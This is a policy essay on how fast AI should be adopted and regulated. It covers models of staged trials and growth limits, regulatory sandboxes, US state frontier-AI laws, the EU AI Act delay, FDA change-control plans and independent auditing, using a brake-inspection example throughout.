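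Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, a useful product may never get past the trial, and that counts as a success in their model. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, but their model leaves out developers who are optimistic because they understand the product better.

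A trial is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the product. In the model, an irreversible release has no trial stage, so the regulator has to allow or forbid the product based on what it already knows. This applies to open-weight AI models, since parameters given to 10,000 outsiders would probably reach everyone. The developer could run a trial on its own computers before publishing the parameters. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of a limited trial, although its partners' main job was defensive security work.

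Firms that buy AI have a private reason to start small too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy a system fully, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment earns money at once but may leave the firm with an obsolete design, so faster progress at the frontier can delay it. Faster progress can also make pilots more valuable, because what a firm learns about its own data and staff remains useful whichever model it eventually buys. If the firm can replace parts of the system easily enough, immediate full deployment becomes the best choice.

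On this evidence, an adoption subsidy should pay for the pilot and for keeping the system replaceable, and let the firm decide on the rest. A brake maker with twelve production lines might get a grant for one and nothing for the other eleven. Paying for all twelve at once would reward it for committing before it had the pilot's results, and possibly shortly before a better system came out.

### A limit on growth

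The regulator in the two-stage model sees the trial's results. In reality, a developer may not share everything it knows, and the regulator may not even know what the developer can learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that gives the best guaranteed result however the developer learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a fixed fee and a hard cap on scale, with no extra charge for growth below the cap. The developer gains more from growth than society does, or loses less if the technology proves harmful. So if the developer's private information is bad enough to make it stop, society would want it to stop too, and the policy shouldn't interfere. The danger is the opposite case, which they call "weak optimism". Each month without an accident makes the developer slightly more confident, enough for it to want more growth but not enough for society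 to want it. Under an ordinary tax on each unit of growth, this can continue until the losses are enormous. A cap stops it, and the regulator can raise or lower the cap as its beliefs change.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers learning both from using a technology and from waiting. Using the technology risks scaling up something harmful that nobody can scale back, while waiting delays the benefits. In this setting, the regulator gets the best guarantee by limiting how much the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. To set the limit, the regulator works out the growth path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and forbids the developer to exceed it.

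For the inspection system, the limit might be five plants in the first year, ten in the second and twenty in the third. If reports of missed cracks were rare, the regulator could allow all fifty in the fourth year. If the supplier itself found a fault at the seventh plant, it could stop there without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit of this kind leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had made every decision itself. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, which matters because a developer may ignore a limit it expects the government to drop.

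The drawback of the guarantee is that a supplier that privately knows its system is safe has to go at the same pace as one that is guessing, unless it can convince the regulator. A regulator with few experts will have little information of its own and will set poor limits, which is why Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) stress the importance of expertise.

Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the harm itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology may become safe over time, for example because safety research succeeds or new laws take effect. The hospital that needs two years to replace an old computer system would benefit from such a delay.

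A subsidy for each new plant fits badly with such a limit, even if the supplier never exceeds it. The policy works because the supplier stops when it has bad news, and the subsidy gives it a reason to keep building. A single grant that doesn't depend on the number of plants avoids this problem.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his model, AI raises the growth rate but has a small probability of killing everyone. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, whether to use AI at all depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life.

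A simplified gamble shows why this limit matters. Suppose two people each value life at today's income at 6 units and death at 0. For the first, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 units, without limit. For the second, a tenfold rise from today's level adds 0.9 units, and no rise could add more than 1. The highest risk of death each would accept is as follows.

| Consumption rises | No limit to the benefit | Benefit can't exceed 1 unit |
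| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| A thousandfold | 54% | 14% |

The first person accepts more risk as the possible fortune grows. The second has almost everything money can buy after the first tenfold rise, and so won't risk much more for further gains. Both figures leave out future generations, who would never exist if the gamble went wrong. Including them could greatly lower the acceptable risk, but growth would also benefit them, so the answer depends on ethical judgements that economics can't settle.

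Jones mainly asks how much risk to take, which is a separate question from whether going slower reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on a distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that builds up with progress. If humanity faces a 1 percent risk in each year that it has dangerous models and weak safeguards, spending 20 years in that state instead of 10 raises the total risk from about 10 to 18 percent. If each of ten generations of models brings a 1 percent risk, the total is about 10 percent no matter how quickly they arrive.

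In the second case, slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the next generation safer. In the paper's model, developers build up safety knowledge with the same computing power they use to advance the frontier. Nobody knows how productive this safety research will be. If it achieved little during a pause, the pause would delay the benefits and leave the risk about the same.

For subsidies, the most important distinction is between developing AI and using it. Helping a brake maker buy an existing inspection system adds almost nothing directly to the risk of extinction. Paying a frontier developer to train its next model sooner might add more. The brake maker's fees also help pay for that next model, but they are a tiny share of the developer's income.

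### Who estimates the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to 20 percent to include lesser disasters. They assumed the range of damage, from one to five times a sector's output. Under their formula, every sector would be using the slower-growing technology after about 14 years if the starting belief were 2 percent, compared with a little over 40 years if it were 20 percent.

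Expert opinion doesn't narrow this range much. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper cites research in which forecasts of AI's worst outcomes differed by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A government could get almost any speed from the model by choosing which experts' forecasts to use. The models are therefore more useful for identifying what matters, such as whether users can go back after adopting the technology, than for deciding how many years to wait.

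Those who supply the estimates also have interests. Developers know the most about their models, but they profit from releasing them. A safety agency may get blamed for an accident but get no credit when a benefit arrives on time. These problems are harder to manage for a general-purpose model than for brake inspection, where engineers can count cracks and insurers can price accidents.

### Competition between countries

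Most of these models include only one government. In practice, a country that slows down while others don't gives up benefits at home and remains exposed to harms that cross borders. Liz Kendall made this kind of argument against a pause. It is convincing for an AI model's hacking ability, because an attacker can use the model from anywhere. It is weak for brake inspection, because British drivers are no safer if British plants install an untested system before German plants do.

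A country that waits can gain by learning from other countries' mistakes without suffering the harm itself. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning, because every country would like another to go first. Governments could share reports of faults, which would let each of them adopt AI sooner and at less risk.

Whether governments could agree to slow down depends on what they want. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will cooperate. If the comparison holds, trust and inspection could be enough, because no government would want to break an agreement that the others were keeping. If being first brings a lasting military advantage, each government would gain by breaking the agreement, and trust would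 not be enough. *AI regulation* describes how such zero-sum disputes can lead governments to retaliate against each other's policies and end up isolated. Adoption by ordinary firms looks more like the stag hunt, since a German factory that makes better brakes doesn't make a British one worse at making them, though it may take some of its customers.

### What waiting costs

Delay reduces output even when nothing goes wrong. Furman's essay *Regulating AI*, written before the recent rise in business use, gave estimates that AI would add 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. If the whole gain arrived a year late, output would be 0.1 to 1 percent lower in each year of the faster growth. For an economy of £3 trillion, that is £3 billion to £30 billion a year. A delay that prevents a disaster would easily be worth this, but one that only postpones it by a year might not be.

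In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the old technology does no damage, which makes waiting look safer than it often is. Human inspectors, for example, also miss cracks. The inspection system misses one dangerous crack in 200. If inspectors miss one in 100, each year of delay lets through twice as many cracked parts as the system would, and the cautious choice is to install it soon and monitor it closely. If inspectors miss one in 1,000, the system makes things worse, and governments should not subsidize it. Testing both on the same castings would establish which is safer faster than general arguments about AI could.

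### Whether anyone can control the pace

In all these models, someone can choose how widely people use the technology. Governments don't have that control, and they can't measure adoption well. A limit on the number of firms using AI would also not cover employees' unapproved use of chatbots or overnight upgrades to existing tools.

Deployment is easier to control when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because it knows how many customers it has and can limit their number, their requests or what the model may do for them. A regulator could check the developer's records. It could also restrict a particular use, such as letting an AI system approve brake parts without human review, because few plants make those parts and those plants are already open to inspection. Any limit on an open-weight model has to apply before its developer publishes it.

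A limit on customers also doesn't restrict the developer's own use of a new model. Koh and Sanguanmoo's idea of scale covers development as well as deployment, so a speed limit could in principle apply to training too. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also write that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training larger models looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them.

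## Which rules allow quick deployment while keeping oversight?

Governments step in at particular moments, and none sets the kind of speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. A government may supervise a trial, require documents when a developer releases a model, demand a report after an accident, or postpone a duty until firms can meet it. These rules differ in how long they delay a product and how much officials learn from them.

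### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms may test a product under relaxed or adapted rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, admitted its first group of companies in November 2016, and more than 50 countries have followed. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes the FCA's process. Firms apply, and the FCA selects those whose product is new, would benefit British consumers, and comes with a test plan and customer protections. Each firm gets a case officer and a restricted authorisation, tries the product on a limited number of customers and reports regularly. After six months it submits a final report and leaves the sandbox, often to apply for full authorisation.

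In a sandbox, the regulator sees the product working with real customers while few people are exposed, but such a small trial can easily miss rare faults. If the brake maker were allowed to drop a required human check on one of its twelve lines for six months, the regulator would also need a test on castings with known cracks.

The British government wants to extend sandboxes to AI in every industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposes letting ministers suspend or alter particular rules for a limited time. Each firm would get a licence with its own safeguards, and officials could end a trial at any point. Customers would keep their usual rights to compensation. If a trial went well, ministers might be able to make the change permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a new Act.

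One possible sandbox trial would let an AI system report some medical scans alone. British law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting an X-ray, so AI can only assist. But the department also wants "red lines" around rules that no sandbox may change, including safety provisions. The X-ray rule protects patients, so the government will have to decide which safety rules the red lines cover. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, wants safety standards to stay in place wherever harm could be irreversible. It also warns of "risk washing", in which an official scheme makes a risky product look safe.

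The version that Britain launched in June 2026 only gives advice. It starts with legal services, where four regulators will jointly help firms understand the existing rules. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, taking part doesn't count as approval and leaves every legal requirement unchanged. The scheme can therefore save firms only the time they would have lost to confusion about the rules.

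The UK government needs new powers to suspend rules for sandbox trials, and planned to take them in its Regulating for Growth Bill. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), its guide for businesses, explains that the government has to legislate for each sandbox before any firm can apply. Sandboxes are meant to save time, but the first firm in a new field could wait a long time for a trial.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. The Act still applies inside it, but authorities can't fine a firm that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. The firm remains liable for any damage to others. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use as evidence that its system complies.

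*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that Spain opened its regulatory sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and used the experience to write guidance for other firms. In August 2025, Spain was the only EU member state with a sandbox running. Governments now have until August 2027 to open theirs, a year longer than the EU AI Act first allowed. Marcelin warns that firms may look for the country with the least demanding sandbox.

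Canada's Bill C-15 would go much further than a trial of one product by letting ministers exempt a company from some federal laws for up to three years, extendable once. After objections in Parliament, the government agreed that two ministers must approve each exemption, consult the public and report back, according to Castanet's *Liberals accept Conservative budget amendments on 'regulatory sandboxes'*.

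### What the financial sandbox achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes is about how much capital firms raise. Cornelli and colleagues studied the 118 firms that entered the FCA's sandbox in five rounds between 2016 and 2019. The FCA picks promising firms, which could make a comparison with other firms misleading, so they compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. After entering, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, or $700,000 on average, and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

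Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed a case officer less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reduced regulatory costs and acted as a stamp of approval for investors who knew little about a firm.

The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry. Since the test lasts six months, much of the extra money must have arrived before the firm handed in its final report. Investors seem to have responded to the FCA's choice of the firm rather than to any finding that the product was safe.

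The study did not measure safety. It has no figures on complaints, losses to customers or dangerous products that the FCA stopped, and Cornelli and colleagues write that the sandbox was too new to judge its effects on consumers or financial stability. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and to file patents. Those are benefits to the firms and don't show whether customers were protected, since a firm can survive by selling a harmful product.

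In its call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, the British government cites a 2023 OECD report and expects much larger effects, with participants receiving 6.6 times more investment and products reaching the market 40 percent faster. The 40 percent figure compares firms in the FCA's wider innovation programme with firms going through standard authorisation. If the FCA admits better-prepared firms, some of them would have been quicker anyway. The 15 percent estimate is a safer guide to the effect on investment, though even that may not carry over from payment apps to AI systems that read scans.

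### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can run something like a sandbox without government involvement. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. In that time the selected organisations could fix flaws in their software, and Anthropic could prepare safeguards for the public version. Two months is long enough to fix a web browser but far too short to replace a hospital's old scanners. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better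 in practice at finding them. The restriction thus had a sound basis, but nobody has shown how many attacks it prevented.

Staged release also favours the organisations given early access. A small software company may have the same flaws in its code as a large one but learn about them later. The developer chooses who gets access, and no law requires it to tell the government what those organisations find. Sending risky requests to a weaker model is fairer in one respect, because everyone can use the new model for most requests from the same day. But a security firm with a legitimate reason for a risky request may get a worse answer.

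### Publishing, reporting and audits

American states have let developers decide when to release models but required them to publish how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, in which large developers must summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, which tests tied to public release can miss.

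New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

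Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days |
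| RAISE Act (New York) | Begins January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Begins January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual outside audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

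The state laws add little time, since large developers already write most of the required documents. OpenAI released four models between April and November 2026 while SB 53 was in force. Officials learn what a company says it does and what has gone badly wrong, and an audit should also tell them whether the company does what it says. They would learn far more under the SAFE AI Act, because evaluators inside a company could see a model during training. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI would release seven or eight models in that time at its recent pace.

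### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, whereas the state laws let them release it if officials do nothing.

Opponents of such rules argue that they delay useful products, and the delay can grow if the regulator is short of staff. Suppose a developer submits a new model every 75 days, and the only qualified team needs 90 days to test each one. The first model waits 90 days. Each later model must also wait for the team to finish the one before it, so the fifth waits 150 days. A second team would prevent this queue, and so would starting tests during training.

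Approval could also entrench large firms. If approval costs $5 million in staff time and testing, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but 10 percent for one with $50 million. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures on British regulation in general that show the same pattern. The smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

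To avoid burdening start-ups, the law can exempt small firms, as New York's does. Training a frontier model is also so expensive that the cost of approval would rarely keep a start-up out. But a small company can produce a dangerous model, for example by adapting someone else's. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would cover that case, and the government could pay for the tests.

Approval delays also matter less to some users than to others. If approval takes a month, a programmer who switches models on release day loses a month. The brake maker loses very little, because its supplier needs a year or two to turn a model into an inspection system. But if the supplier depends on each upgrade, approval would also delay improvements, including safety fixes, unless the law exempted them.

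The case for requiring approval is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release. But the worry about entrenchment is also strongest for them, because they are the main alternative to paying one of a few large companies. A law could require approval only for open-weight models with the most dangerous abilities.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection need not delay a release, but officials may find a problem only after the model is public. The power would also be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

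### The White House accord

Besides monitoring and outside audits, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for an internal team to check that the monitoring works, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also calls for an independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from that team and the auditor, and to make sure that staff fix the problems.

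Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words, and names no common auditor. The accord also sets no waiting period, so a company can release a model before its auditor has looked at it. The reports go to the company's board, so the government may learn less from the accord than California learns from SB 53.

The accord could still matter. A board committee that has read about a serious fault can't later claim ignorance, which might count against the company in a lawsuit. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law, and companies that already have auditors would find such a law easier to accept. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the accord is also a change of course for the administration, whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed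 outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Europe's postponement

The EU has given firms more time by delaying parts of its AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment did not delay the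 separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. A firm that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself how accurate or robust a system must be. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The first one appeared in October 2026. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

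EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that potentially harmful systems can now stay in use for longer without these safeguards. It also thinks that reopening a law before it applies teaches companies to treat implementation as a second chance to lobby. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted any delay to be unconditional and non-renewable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but is also dissatisfied with the result, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and saying that Brussels has only gained time.

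Some effects of the delay will outlast it. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin, until its maker changes the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Regulators will also have less information in the meantime, because the EU's public register of high-risk systems won't open until the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*). Postponing the duties but opening the register earlier would have given firms nearly the same relief and let officials see which systems were in use.

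The amendment also leaves it unclear which duties apply to a firm like the brake maker. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the legislators' reasons, excludes AI that deals only with "non-safety related aspects" of quality control from the definition of a safety component. Finding dangerous cracks is plainly related to safety, but the inspection system is factory equipment, not part of the car, and AI built into machinery now falls mainly under separate machinery rules. The supplier would probably need a lawyer to work out its duties, and more time alone won't help with that.

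### Approving changes in advance

An AI product may change many times a year, so a rule that requires approval for each version suits it badly. American medical regulation partly addresses this problem. A device maker normally needs new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For most AI devices, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the company. Since December 2022, the law has also let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews along with the device.

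FDA guidance from December 2024 describes a plan in which the maker of an AI medical device lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a tool that finds fractures might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals. Each new version might have to find at least 95 percent of the fractures in 2,000 scans that the maker kept out of training, and do no worse than the old version for any age group. A version that passes can go to hospitals at once. Without the plan, four such updates a year would need four reviews, which could take up nearly the whole year.

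The plan shows the FDA in advance what may change and what evidence the maker will collect. But the FDA usually learns less about each update than it would from a new application, because the maker keeps the results in its own records. The plan also can't make up for a first review that involved no trial on patients. It works only for changes the maker can describe, and if the product relies on another company's general-purpose model, the maker may not know what the next upgrade will alter.

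European law has a similar provision for changes that a maker sets out at the first assessment. Britain's medicines regulator is using its sandbox, the AI Airlock, to study how often developers can safely update tools that transcribe and summarise conversations between doctors and patients.

The brake maker could adopt the same idea without a regulator. Its contract could let the supplier install a new version only after that version caught every crack in the short test on 600 cracked castings. The brake maker would need to keep the castings secret from the supplier and replace some of them regularly. Otherwise, the supplier might build a system that works well on those 600 castings but poorly on others.

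### Certificates and trust

Ministers and some advocates of testing argue that assurance speeds adoption, because firms will buy AI sooner if someone independent has checked it. This is plausible for a small manufacturer that can't run its own tests. A direct test would be to offer similar firms the same product with and without a certificate and count how many buy it, but there seems to be no such published trial.

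The indirect evidence is mixed. The FCA's stamp of approval helped firms raise money, but that doesn't show it would persuade customers. Britain's call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab reports that 60 percent of businesses answering an earlier consultation called regulation a barrier to adopting AI, while hardly any American plant managers named it as their main obstacle in the 2021 survey. The two results can't be compared directly, because the businesses in the consultation chose to respond and could name several barriers. In factories at least, lower costs would probably increase adoption more than clearer rules and certificates would.

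What the certificate covers also matters. The only EU standard published by October 2026 covers a supplier's quality management, meaning how it organises its work, keeps records and handles complaints. A supplier could meet that standard and still sell a system that misses cracks under a particular factory's lighting.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants next year's contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These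 auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Companies under the White House accord will choose their own auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat did. A government could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. None of these changes has to delay a release. But they would require more auditors, and the few organisations that can evaluate a frontier model are already struggling to keep up.
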